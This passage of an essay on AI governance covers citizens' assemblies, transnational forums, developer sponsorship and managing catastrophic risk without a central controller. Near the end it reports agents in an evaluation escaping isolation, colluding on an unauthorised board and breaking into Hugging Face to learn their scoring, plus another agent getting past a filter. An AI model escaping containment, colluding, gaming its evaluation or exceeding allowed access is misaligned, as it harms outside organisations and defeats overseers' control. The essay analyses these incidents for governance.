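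These ties do not show that anyone distorted a result. Huang and colleagues published their data and reported a measure on which Anthropic's own constitution did better, and OpenAI listed many weaknesses in its survey. Developers also have knowledge that a forum needs. The greater danger is that researchers drift towards questions that developers are happy to have answered. An organisation that hopes for another grant has a reason to ask how a chatbot should discuss politics rather than whether its sponsor should stop training larger models.

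Suppose an assembly of 200 people is deciding whether a company may release a model that can carry out cyberattacks. The company pays for the hotel, its engineers provide the only technical evidence, and its model summarises the discussions. Everyone acts honestly, but the members never hear from an engineer who thinks the safety tests were too easy, and the model lists one member's question about those tests under "other comments". The assembly approves the release without having examined the main risk.

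Public funding would remove part of the problem. The law could require frontier developers to pay a fixed levy into a fund for such assemblies, so that a company could not withdraw its money after an unwelcome result. An independent commission could choose the questions, and critics of the company could see the same test results as its engineers. The organisers could use models from two different developers to summarise the discussions, and have people check the summaries against the transcripts.

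Embedded evaluators need similar protection. If the company they inspect pays them directly and can end their contract, they have a reason to soften a report that would delay a valuable model.

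## Deliberative forums on AI governance across borders

A national citizens' assembly can advise its own parliament, but many people affected by AI live in countries with no authority over the companies that build it. A resident of Lima, for example, cannot vote on how the United States regulates a model trained in Texas. Transnational deliberative forums try to give such people a hearing. They bring together ordinary people from several countries, selected to resemble a wider population, to learn about a question, discuss it, and make recommendations or record their views.

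Diplomats also meet across borders, but they speak for governments. Expert panels choose their members for their knowledge. Stakeholder meetings bring in companies, charities and universities that can afford to attend. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes a workshop where participants worried that such meetings often empower only those with money and specialised knowledge.

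Global polls reach ordinary people. Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in 2026, but a question that makes sense in one country could confuse people in another (Lau and Nugroho, 2026, *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*). The organizers of a forum can explain the subject before asking participants for their opinions, though a forum costs far more per person than a poll.

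### How organisers build a global assembly

The most ambitious recent example dealt with food and climate. No complete list of the world's population exists, so the organisers used an algorithm to pick points on a map in September 2025, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026). Densely populated regions had a higher chance of selection, and the organisers slightly favoured places threatened by climate change. Local organisations then looked for potential participants near each point, and the organisers selected 105 members from this group in January 2026.

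The second step is less random than the first. A farmer the local organisation already knows is more likely to hear about the assembly than a neighbour who avoids such groups. The organisers tried to correct for this by balancing the final group on traits such as age, gender and education.

Each member had a community host, who helped with translation and practical problems. Members met online for 14 three-hour sessions, in working groups based on time zones, with professional moderators. They heard from scientists, compared possible futures, weighed who would gain or lose from each option and drafted recommendations. *Global assemblies*, by the Global Citizens' Assembly, adds that the organisers paid members for their time so that poorer people could take part.

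The members then voted, and the organisers passed the results to governments and international bodies. An assembly on AI would need the same steps, but choosing who should receive its recommendations would be harder, because AI has no equivalent of the annual UN conference where governments negotiate climate policy under a treaty.

### Dividing 100 seats

If a global assembly on AI allotted 100 seats by population, India would get about 18, China 17 and the United States four. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would be entitled to 0.3 of a seat, so a simple lottery would give it no seat about three times in four.

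AI computing capacity is much more concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI clusters it identified, and China about 15%. The data ended in March 2025 and covered only 10–20% of the world's total, so the true shares today may be quite different.

| | Seats by population | Seats by computing capacity |
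|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 75 |
| China | 17 | 15 |
| All other countries, including India | 79 | 10 |

Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, treats equal weight for every person as a reasonable default for research that claims to be global, though he accepts that a survey on AI governance might instead weight countries by their AI capability or regulatory influence. Giving Americans 75 seats in an assembly would reproduce the imbalance the assembly was meant to correct, but if they have only four, the US government may find its recommendations easy to ignore.

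A square-root rule like Penrose's would not resolve this. It would cut India and China to four or five seats each, but it would also cut the United States to about two, because the many small countries would gain seats.

The voting rule can matter as much as the number of seats each country holds. If a recommendation needed 85% support, 16 opponents could block it. China's 17 members could block it by voting together, but the four American members could not, even though the United States has most of the chips.

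### Forums with technology companies

Meta has run several Community Forums to collect public opinion on its products. Democracy Technologies, a news site, reports that the forum on generative AI was Meta's third, and its second with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The Stanford team published the results in April 2024 in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). The forum ran on Stanford's online platform, which uses AI to help manage discussions in several languages. Barry and colleagues credit the platform's forums with shifting participants' opinions and increasing their trust in democratic processes.

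Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes two forums on AI chatbots and agents, apparently including Meta's, which brought together 1,500 people from six countries, among them Brazil, Germany and India. Participants accepted various uses of chatbots as long as users were properly informed. Before the generative AI forum's results came out, a Meta spokesperson told Democracy Technologies that the commitment was "very real", but that the company was still working out how to use such input in its decisions.

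Stanford then organised a forum on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part in November 2025. They read briefing materials, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Academics and non-profit organisations had checked the materials for balance.

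The participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial decisions. They became more open to these riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or asked for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of assuming them.

These instructions are useful for someone designing a shopping assistant, but the forum, like the developers' own consultations, left out the decisions that matter most for catastrophic risk. Cohere's chief AI officer said the findings underscored the importance of areas the company was already focusing on. Neither she nor Meta promised a specific change in their published responses. Stanford planned another forum for 2026 with more companies and a wider range of subjects.

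### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in the 2023 constitution exercise, now runs a more frequent global forum called Global Dialogues. For each round, it recruits about 1,000 people through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Participants spend about half an hour on another platform, Remesh, writing answers to open questions and voting on other people's.

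*How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), published on Prolific's own website, explains how participants are recruited. The organisers set quotas for large regions in proportion to population, so if 8.5% of the world's people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of the sample should too. Where participants are scarce, people from any country in the region can join on a first-come, first-served basis. The platform translates between seven language groups during the conversation. Preliminary results take one or two weeks, whereas the food and climate assembly took about six months from the first lottery to the last session.

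The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports that 28% of participants in 2025 thought AI should overrule existing rules or authorities when its calculations pointed to a better result. It also reports that 58% thought AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives.

To judge how far such figures describe the world, Hadfield, who is affiliated with the project, compared seven of its samples with the global population. For each demographic group *i*, let *p*ᵢ be its share of the sample and *q*ᵢ its share of the population. His index is:

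1 − ½ Σ|*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

If half of a population lives in cities but 80% of the sample does, the index is 1 − ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7. Matching the population would require replacing 30% of the sample with people from the countryside.

The Global Dialogues samples scored almost 1 for gender and averaged 0.83 for continents. When Hadfield divided people by country, gender and age together, the score fell to between 0.33 and 0.36. This division creates so many small groups that even a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 would score only 0.79.

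Analysts can give extra weight to people from under-represented groups, but the result then depends heavily on a few individuals. After this adjustment, an average wave of 1,075 people is as informative as a simple random sample of 189. For a result near 50%, that raises the margin of error from about three percentage points to seven. The 58% who preferred AI to their representatives would still be a majority at the low end of that margin, but only just. Weighting also cannot correct for a preference for AI among people who join online research platforms, and about half of the participants used AI daily by choice.

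The project calls Global Dialogues the world's most representative source of evidence on what people want from AI. The claim has some support, because the long-running World Values Survey covers fewer countries and so scores only about 0.20 on the same detailed measure. But the World Values Survey is as informative as a simple random sample of almost 5,700 people. The project also says that over 10,000 people took part in six dialogues during 2025, while Hadfield counts about 7,500 in seven. The larger figure may include other exercises.

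The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* invites organisations to become a "committed audience", which commits them only to take public opinion into account. The project says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes have used the results to test their assumptions and plan evaluations, but its review of the year does not name a decision that any of them changed.

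### Global citizens' assemblies and AI

The first global citizens' assembly met in 2021. According to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis Evaluation Report*, 100 people chosen by lottery deliberated for 68 hours over 11 weeks and produced a declaration for the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Tech Policy Press's *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* reports that supporters launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in September 2024, with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others.

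The assembly on food and climate, which was part of this movement, agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85% support. One was that at least three-quarters of farm subsidies should reward sustainable practices. Support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the process, including among people from livestock-farming communities (Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026)).

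Rich Wilson, who wrote that account, works for the Iswe Foundation, one of the bodies behind the assembly. He concedes that governments can decide whether to listen. The result still shows that people from more than 60 countries can agree on specific, costly measures, though their compatriots might not agree, since most countries had only one or two members.

Nobody appears to have held a global assembly on AI with members chosen by lottery. In 2024, Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* set out five possible designs, including one in which citizens would review AI summits and scientific reports. Smaller assemblies have taken place within countries. In November 2025, 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals on AI, which appear in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

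The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a collection of over 80 participatory projects on AI from the past five years, with more than 200,000 participants from over 95 countries. These projects mostly lack a shared route to the people who make international decisions.

### The official channels

Governments discuss AI at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* observes that the focus had moved from existential risk at the first summit to development and inclusion by the New Delhi summit of February 2026. Tang thought the New Delhi summit's idea of democratising AI was too narrow because it concentrated on access to computing power. She wanted co-operatives, charities and other organisations outside both the state and ordinary business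 to audit AI systems and search them for weaknesses.

Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* describes a consultation that drew 55 written submissions. The organisers said their analysis was not statistically representative. A consultation like this can collect good ideas, but it mainly reaches people who know about the summit and have time to write.

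The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and other interested parties. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026. The UN has also created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. Neither body selects members of the public by lottery.

Campaigners want to connect official bodies to public deliberation. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) urged the organisers to make use of people's wish to be included. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies et al., 2026) went further and proposed "docking points" at which official bodies would hear and respond to evidence from public deliberations. Its model is a citizens' track launched at the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil.

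The most important channel for frontier AI may be between the United States and China, the two countries with the most computing power. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The next exchange is due by November, and neither government has announced a role for the public.

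None of these channels is known to have a formal duty to answer citizens' recommendations. Paris offers an example of a stronger connection. As Barry and colleagues recount, the city wrote its permanent citizens' assembly into the council's rules in 2021. Members, politicians and civil servants then met three times to turn 43 ideas into a bill with 20 measures on homelessness, and the council passed it in July 2024. They also agreed to review progress after a year. A UN body cannot pass a law in this way, but its members could agree to publish a reasoned reply to each recommendation.

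### Objections to global forums

Critics can object that there is no global public to represent. Voters in a country share laws, taxes and usually news media, whereas members of a global assembly may share only the problem in front of them. Even the word "citizen" caused disagreement at Connected by Data's workshop, because it can exclude immigrants and refugees. Defenders can reply that people exposed to the same danger have a reason to discuss it together, whether or not they form a nation. Their shared exposure justifies giving them a hearing, but it does not authorize a few of them to make rules for everyone else.

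A more immediate problem is that members from states that punish dissent may not say what they think. A Chinese member, for example, may support a limit on her government's AI programme but say the opposite on a video call. Organisers can hide names and hold secret votes, but local hosts still know who took part, and the authorities can pressure those hosts.

An old survey technique offers some protection. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If true support is 40%, about 70% will answer yes, because 50% get heads and another 20% get tails and agree. The organisers can estimate true support without knowing what any individual thinks. But the coin adds a lot of random variation, so the method needs hundreds of people from a country, not 17. It also doesn't protect people who fear punishment just for taking part.

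AI translation could let one culture's assumptions shape everyone's contributions. An older study by Anthropic found that a model's answers tended to resemble the opinions of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not necessarily bring the answers closer to the views of that language's speakers. The study did not test how accurately the model translates, but a model that rewrites or summarises what people say could introduce a similar bias.

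Human interpreters, like the food assembly's community hosts, can catch translation mistakes, and members can check their own words translated back into their language. Neither check addresses the wording of the original questions. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), which combined a pilot in six countries with a review of 44 papers, found that public surveys on AI were prone to Western assumptions about ethics and social values. People from several regions would need to help write the questions, not just translate them.

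Global forums, like national ones, can depend on their sponsors. The Collective Intelligence Project lists Google's charitable arm among its funders and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among its partners, and invites outside organisations to submit questions. Brazil backed the food assembly, whose organisers say they framed the topic to reflect Brazil's role as a major food producer. Organisers could limit sponsors' influence by reserving part of each meeting for a subject the members choose and by seeking money from several governments with conflicting interests.

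Having the UN host would not satisfy everyone either. Some workshop participants distrusted it and cited reports that it had censored critical speeches at its AI for Good summit.

Finally, nobody can enforce a global assembly's recommendations. It depends on many reluctant governments, whereas a national assembly may depend on only one reluctant parliament. Supporters can reply that a forum can still influence governments that have enforcement powers, particularly if it gives them information they lack.

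### Finding red lines that rivals share

Governments may not know what limits on AI the public in a rival country would accept. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Forums could look for other red lines, meaning uses or capabilities of AI that both populations think nobody should pursue.

A global assembly with only four American members is poorly suited to this task, because four people cannot show what Americans think. It would be better to hold a forum of at least a few hundred people in each country and give every forum the same evidence and questions. The organisers should count each country's support separately. Suppose 80% of Chinese participants and 30% of Americans would let each country inspect the other's data centres. Weighting the results by population would give about 70% support overall and hide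 that most Americans reject the idea.

Opposed groups have deliberated before. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes online dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, held on the platform that Global Dialogues uses. It also reports that the UN has run more than 60 such dialogues in places including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti, and that a UN envoy used them to support ceasefire negotiations in Libya. Peacebuilders already want to find common ground, so their agreement is weak evidence about the wider population. The Libyan case is closer to what the United States and China would need, because the dialogues supported talks between people who could make commitments.

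The results might change what negotiators think is politically possible. If both governments assume that their own citizens would see restraint as weakness, published evidence of support in both countries could make it easier to propose a limit. The evidence would have less effect in China, where leaders do not face competitive elections and can suppress a result they dislike.

The question would also have to be specific. Almost everyone may agree that AI should never escape human control, but negotiators need to know which systems count as dangerous, what inspections each side would allow and what should happen after a violation.

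## Managing catastrophic risk without a central controller

A limit on AI that rival publics both accept still has to hold when a company, a government or a small group would gain by breaking it. A central controller could enforce the limit everywhere. The case for managing without one rests on four premises:

1. A central controller is itself a catastrophic risk.
2. Distributed societies can manage catastrophic risks if their coordination capacity is high enough.
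3. Collaborative tools raise that capacity.
4. They raise it far enough and fast enough.

If the tools help but arrive too late, a society that has refused a controller will face the danger without either.

### Bostrom's remedies and their dangers

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers two main remedies for a world in which mass destruction has become easy. Preventive policing would stop individuals and small groups before they act. Global governance would restrain states and make each one police its own territory, since a country that failed to do so could endanger all the others.

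Bostrom illustrates the policing with a deliberately disturbing thought experiment, the "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive, and if it detects something suspicious, an officer checks the feed and can send someone to intervene. Bostrom calculates that if this cost $140 per person each year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of the world's economic output.

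He also explains how such remedies could go wrong. A despotic government could use the surveillance to crush its opponents. A harmful ideology or interest group might capture a world government, which could then forbid the political experiments that would reveal a better system. Such a government would also be further from the people it ruled than any national one.

The first premise is hard to deny, since the leading advocate of these remedies describes their dangers clearly. Civic AI, Tang and Green's website, adds that if a single system governed AI worldwide, an attacker would have only one constitution to reinterpret and one kill switch to disable.

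But a controller could still be the lesser danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a world without one has a 30% chance of catastrophe over a century. A controller would cut that to 5% but has a 20% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If the two dangers are independent and equally bad, the chance of at least one with a controller is 24%, so the controller is slightly safer. If better coordination could cut the 30% to 15%, the world without a controller would be safer. The first premise therefore does not settle the argument without the fourth.

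### Tang on extinction and irreversible harm

Tang defended her position in January 2026 on *Doom Debates*, a programme whose host, Liron Shapira, thinks people are likely to lose control of superintelligent AI. She said her probability of doom was "Not a Number". She defines risk as capability divided by visibility, meaning people's ability to see what a system is doing. Nobody can reliably interpret today's leading models, so in her view visibility is close to zero and the true probability could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

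Shapira objected that a person who put the chance at one in a million would clearly be wrong. He also pointed out that Tang had just given roughly 50% odds of a nuclear war that halves the world's population by 2100. The objection is good because a government cannot use a range that excludes nothing to decide how much to spend on prevention, whereas "between 10% and 90%" would justify spending a great deal.

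Tang takes the risk seriously. She was among the first to sign the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She told Shapira that AI might improve itself very quickly, which people in the field call "foom", and described herself as "a foomer bloomer" because she thinks this could go well. She conceded that "we're certainly doomed" if humanity refuses to switch to kinds of AI that people can inspect.

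By September 2026 she was putting more emphasis on irreversible harm short of extinction. In the interview summarised by SayIt, she imagined AI destroying the systems that let countries work together online, after which the next pandemic could do dozens of times more damage. She contrasted this with the Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that paralysed much of the early internet. She calls the worm a warning shot because engineers repaired the damage and learned from it.

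Tang's practical proposals come largely from cybersecurity. In 2023 she met James Hairston, who led OpenAI's international policy work. Their conversation in *Meeting with OpenAI* contrasts two ways of thinking about dangerous technology. Under nuclear non-proliferation, almost nobody may enrich uranium beyond a certain threshold. In cybersecurity, defenders "assume breach", meaning they expect attackers to get in somewhere, so they share warnings, rehearse their response and invite outsiders to look for weaknesses. Tang wanted AI companies to adopt this mindset rather than rely on non-proliferation alone.

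Assuming that defenses will be breached works best when people can repair the damage. A company can isolate a hacked server and restore its files, but nobody can bring back people killed by a virus. Tang (2026), in *2026-08-29 Platform Originals*, therefore argues that people should experiment freely in small groups where harm is reversible, as the internet's early engineers did, and copy what works. Where harm is irreversible, developers should test models before release, especially for their ability to help make biological or cyber weapons. After release, people should be able to report harms and see which version of the model fixed them. Developers should also be able to prove that they trained the next model on rules the public had revised.

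Open models are hard to fit into this division because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Tang strongly supports open models, but under her own principle the most capable ones would need the strict checks.

She is less enthusiastic about an off switch for AI. When Shapira proposed building one into AI chips, she compared it to a plan to shut down all the world's refrigerators before scientists understood the damage to the ozone layer. She called this "a defensible policy position, but it's not a probable policy position". She would first measure the danger better and develop alternatives, including AI models whose workings are easier to inspect. Shapira replied that the ozone layer would have taken decades to disappear, while some experts expect dangerous AI within five years.

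His reply matters because Tang's plan relies on societies learning from small, local "fires" before a large one arrives. If the first serious failure is one a society can't recover from, it will have no chance to learn.

### Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care

Civic AI is Tang and Green's term for AI that communities can inspect, adjust and switch off. Its six principles, the "6-Pack of Care", build on the work of Joan Tronto, a political theorist who divided good care into phases, from noticing a need to checking whether the help worked. In an Oxford talk in March 2026, Tang said the principles grew out of questions raised by Taiwan's work on fraudulent advertisements.

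Tang (2025), in *plurality and 6pack care*, gives the example of a flooded city that launches a chatbot to help residents apply for emergency cash. Applied to that chatbot, the six principles might require the following:

| Principle | What the city would do |
|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Accept voice notes as well as text, and show people how it used their words |
| Responsibility | Promise payment by a certain date and set money aside in case the system fails |
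| Competence | Test the chatbot alongside the existing process and keep its decisions reversible |
| Responsiveness | Let residents harmed by the chatbot write tests for the next version |
| Solidarity | Let residents move their records to another provider |
| Symbiosis | Limit the chatbot to flood relief and close it when the work is done |

The last principle bears most directly on the problem of a controller. Tang and Green want many local AI stewards instead of one system that manages everything. They call these stewards *kami*, after the spirits of particular places in Japan's Shinto tradition. A kami that looks after a river has no authority over the forest. Green and Tang (2025) add in *6-Pack of Care* that a community could switch off its kami "with no regret" once it was no longer needed.

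Designers would keep a kami within its limits by capping its computing resources, giving it an expiry date and requiring fresh democratic approval for any wider role. For cancer, one system might simulate proteins while another helped clinics share what they had learned, and neither would have an open-ended instruction to cure the disease. Narrow systems are also easier to check, because an inspector knows what they are supposed to do.

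One reader of Tang's talk argued that limits on AI are unstable because any group that removes them gains a large advantage over those that keep them. Tang agreed that this is true where attack is easier than defence. Another reader imagined a community whose AI persuades its members to accept mass killing, and asked whether neighbouring communities could intervene. Intervention would require someone to have authority across community boundaries, but ruling it out would mean that local control protects the killers.

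On their website, Tang and Green describe Civic AI as "partial protection" against an AI system without limits, and say that weapons need separate rules. Oxford's Accelerator Fellowship Programme, which hosts the project, says on its *Civic AI* page that the project should add to existing work on AI alignment, not replace it.

### Making defence easier

Tang would address the problem of unstable limits by making attacks less rewarding. She draws on Buterin's idea of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, from his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Buterin wants inventors to prioritise technologies that help people protect themselves without putting them under anyone's control. His examples include air filters, faster vaccine development and more secure software.

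Suppose each person infected with a new virus infects three others. A single case then leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner air and better masks prevent 70% of transmissions, each person infects only 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out. An escape from one careless laboratory would then cause a local outbreak instead of a pandemic.

Defensive technology complements Plurality's tools by reducing how much agreement and compliance a society needs. The more dangerous actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will carry out a successful attack, but good defences can keep that attack from becoming a catastrophe. They also protect people from accidents and natural diseases, so a government can justify their cost even if nobody ever attacks.

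These defences still require coordination. Someone has to pay for air filters in schools, and a country that installs them in only a tenth of its buildings will get little protection. A virus that infects six people per case would still spread after a 70% reduction, because each infected person would infect 1.8 others. Tang acknowledged in the debate that there may also be periods when attackers are ahead, and said societies should prepare to contain the damage. Shapira made a more basic objection, that if superintelligent systems were fighting for control of the Earth, defending an island like Taiwan would be like wearing a hard hat.

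Buterin does not rely on defence alone. His *d/acc: one year later* (2025) proposes a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if humanity needed more time. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation each week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not keep a favoured company running while shutting down its rivals.

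Such a switch would give its operators much less power than a panopticon would, because they could stop AI but could not read messages or choose which companies survived. But it would be more dangerous than Buterin's other proposals if it failed, since a single hostile or incompetent body could halt all AI systems, including those in hospitals. Still, it is a middle position between leaving frontier compute alone and giving one actor full control over it.

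### An engineered pathogen and a race between developers

The four tests of coordination capacity give very different results for two dangers: many small groups becoming able to engineer a deadly pathogen, and a few frontier developers cutting their safety work to keep up in a race to build more capable AI.

| Test | A pathogen many groups could make | A race between a few developers |
|---|---|---|
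| Detection | Hard: the work is small and easy to hide | Easier: the companies and their largest chip clusters are known |
| Agreement | Almost everyone already opposes the attack | Developers and governments disagree about what to limit |
| Compliance | One person who refuses may be enough | A few companies can watch one another, if they allow inspection |
| Speed | A virus can spread before a legislature meets | Training takes time, but a new capability can appear suddenly |

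Plurality's tools are best at helping people reach agreement, which is the main thing lacking in the AI race but not in the pathogen case. A bridging exercise could help developers, workers and the public agree on which warning signs should stop a training run.

The race may also be an assurance problem. Suppose each of five developers gains $4 billion in avoided risk if all five pause, but loses $6 billion if it pauses alone. A pledge that takes effect only when all five have signed removes the danger of pausing alone, and is worth signing if each company can check that the others comply. Deliberation could help the companies write a pledge they all find fair, and outside evaluators could check that they keep it.

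But if a company expects others to bear the risk, the race is a prisoner's dilemma and the pledge needs penalties for breaking it. Governments may also have to approve such a deal, because competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. If training a dangerous model becomes cheap, limits on a few chip clusters will no longer be enough, and the race will start to resemble the pathogen case.

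States can reduce the risk from pathogens by controlling supplies. Suppose 50 companies sell custom-made DNA and 48 voluntarily check orders for dangerous sequences. An attacker can order from the other two. A law in every producing country could require all 50 to check. Governments could then supervise 50 sellers instead of watching thousands of buyers. Small machines that let people make DNA themselves would weaken this system, so the law would have to cover them too.

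States would also need to inspect laboratories, investigate suspects with a court's permission and keep emergency powers ready for an outbreak. Taiwan's response to COVID-19 worked largely because a command centre already had the legal authority to act. Citizens can help set the limits of these powers beforehand and expose abuses afterwards, but they cannot replace inspectors or quarantine officers.

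The second premise is therefore plausible only if a distributed society includes states that can compel people, as Weyl and Tang accept. Bostrom objects that many separate states may leave a gap. An attacker could use a country with no inspections to prepare a pandemic that kills people everywhere, and better consultation in other countries would not close that country's laboratories. Strong defences would reduce the damage, but nobody has shown that they would be enough against the worst pathogens.

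### Whether coordination can keep up

Shapira guessed that tools like Taiwan's might improve government by 20% but leave most of the old problems in place. Tang accepted that national consultations would not be enough. She wants schools, families and towns to use the same methods, so that people practise cooperation before they need it to deal with something dangerous.

He also doubted there was enough time. He said forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected a decisive advance in AI around 2032. Yet five years after COVID-19 arrived, the United States had still not decided how to test vaccines faster in the next pandemic. Tang replied that political polarisation was the obstacle and that reducing it would make other reforms easier. This is reasonable as a long-term plan, but reducing polarisation is another slow task when time is short.

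Civic AI offers a better answer, in which citizens would deliberate slowly about basic rights, red lines and the conditions for stopping a system. Officials and machines could then act quickly within those limits, and a system that crossed one would pause automatically. The site also argues that AI will speed up deliberation itself. It will speed up translating and summarising what people say, but assembly members will still need time to understand a hard choice, and the losing side will need time to accept the result.

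The events of summer 2026 partly tested whether catastrophic risk can be managed without a central controller. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation would score them.

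OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and coverage by Fortune and Axios let readers trace the response. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, also investigated.

| Date | Event | Days since the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends after three days | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the breach public | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 7 |
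| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training | 36 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their reports | 44 |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes a separate pause of its own | 49 |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI agent gets past an internet filter during training | 69 |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a much wider pause | 74 |

The victim was the first to notice, and detection took a week. Anthropic was slower to detect incidents involving its own models. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed on 30 July that the models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents dating back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

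No person, regulator, treaty or citizens' assembly is known to have coordinated or required the two companies' pauses. Disclosure by Hugging Face and scrutiny from outside investigators probably added pressure. The pauses show that frontier developers can stop valuable work, which is encouraging for the race case. But OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, and within about three weeks another of its agents had escaped a restriction. The Press Trust of India linked OpenAI's wider pause to this escape, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

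A rule agreed in advance could have forced a pause sooner. Suppose the law had required any developer whose agents break into an outside system to stop the related training within 24 hours, and to resume only when an independent evaluator agrees. The rule would have applied to OpenAI by 21 July, four weeks before the company announced its first pause. The gain might have been smaller, because OpenAI contained the agents on 20 July and may have paused training before announcing it. A citizens' assembly could help design such a rule, but a regulator would have to enforce it.

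This breach was a warning shot in Tang's sense. She thought the damage was probably reversible, since Hugging Face could repair its own systems, but said a similar attack on a hospital would be much more serious. The companies learned from the breach, though not quickly enough to prevent another escape, and they would have had no second attempt if the first failure had been irreversible.

Some of the people in the race, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, have since signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In the passage Tang quoted at a workshop in Tokyo, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Tang interpreted this as a call to stop training AI as "slaves" and to treat it as an agent of love. The quoted request is more modest and supports her case better. It suggests that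 some developers would slow down if others did too, but that they do not yet have the tools to arrange this and expect a government to help build them.
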